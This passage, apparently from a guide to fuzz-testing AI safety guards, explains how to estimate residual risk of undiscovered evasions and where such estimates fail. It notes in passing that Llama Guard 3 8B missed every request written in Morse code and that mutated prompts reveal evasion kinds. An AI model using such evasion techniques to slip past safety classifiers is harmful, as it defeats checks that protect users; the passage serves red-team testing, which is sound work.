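The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each test is an independent draw from an unchanging process. It can be too high when discoveries arrive in groups. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a program's hundredth run enters a new area and reaches about 1,000 pieces of code for the first time. Dividing the number of pieces seen once by the number of runs gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's.

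The same correction applies to mutants, because the 20 mutants of one seed aren't independent. The tester can treat each seed as one test and count the seeds that produced a kind of evasion no other seed did. If the three rare kinds came from three different seeds and the other kinds all appeared in several, the chance that a new seed with 20 mutants would reveal a new kind is 3 in 50, or 6%. If all three came from one seed, the chance is 1 in 50, or 2%.

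Guided search causes an error in the opposite direction. It learns from earlier results, so its chance of finding a particular fault rises during the run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates of residual risk were substantially too low for such searches, and developed other estimators for them. A tester who stopped when the standard estimate reached the intended level of risk might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to actually reach it. With a blind loop, the tester can avoid the problem by using the same operators, chosen in the same way, throughout the run.

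The estimate also covers only faults that the tester's check can detect. If a judge wrongly rejects every indirect request, evasions of that kind will never appear on the curve.

More basically, the estimate covers only texts that the same process could produce. Böhme restricts the statistical claims to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds with its operators. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues make the related point that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. A loop that only misspells words could run until its estimate was close to zero while the guard still missed every request in Morse code, as Llama Guard 3 8B did. Once the curve flattens, adding an operator from another attack family is likely to reveal more than trying another million misspellings.
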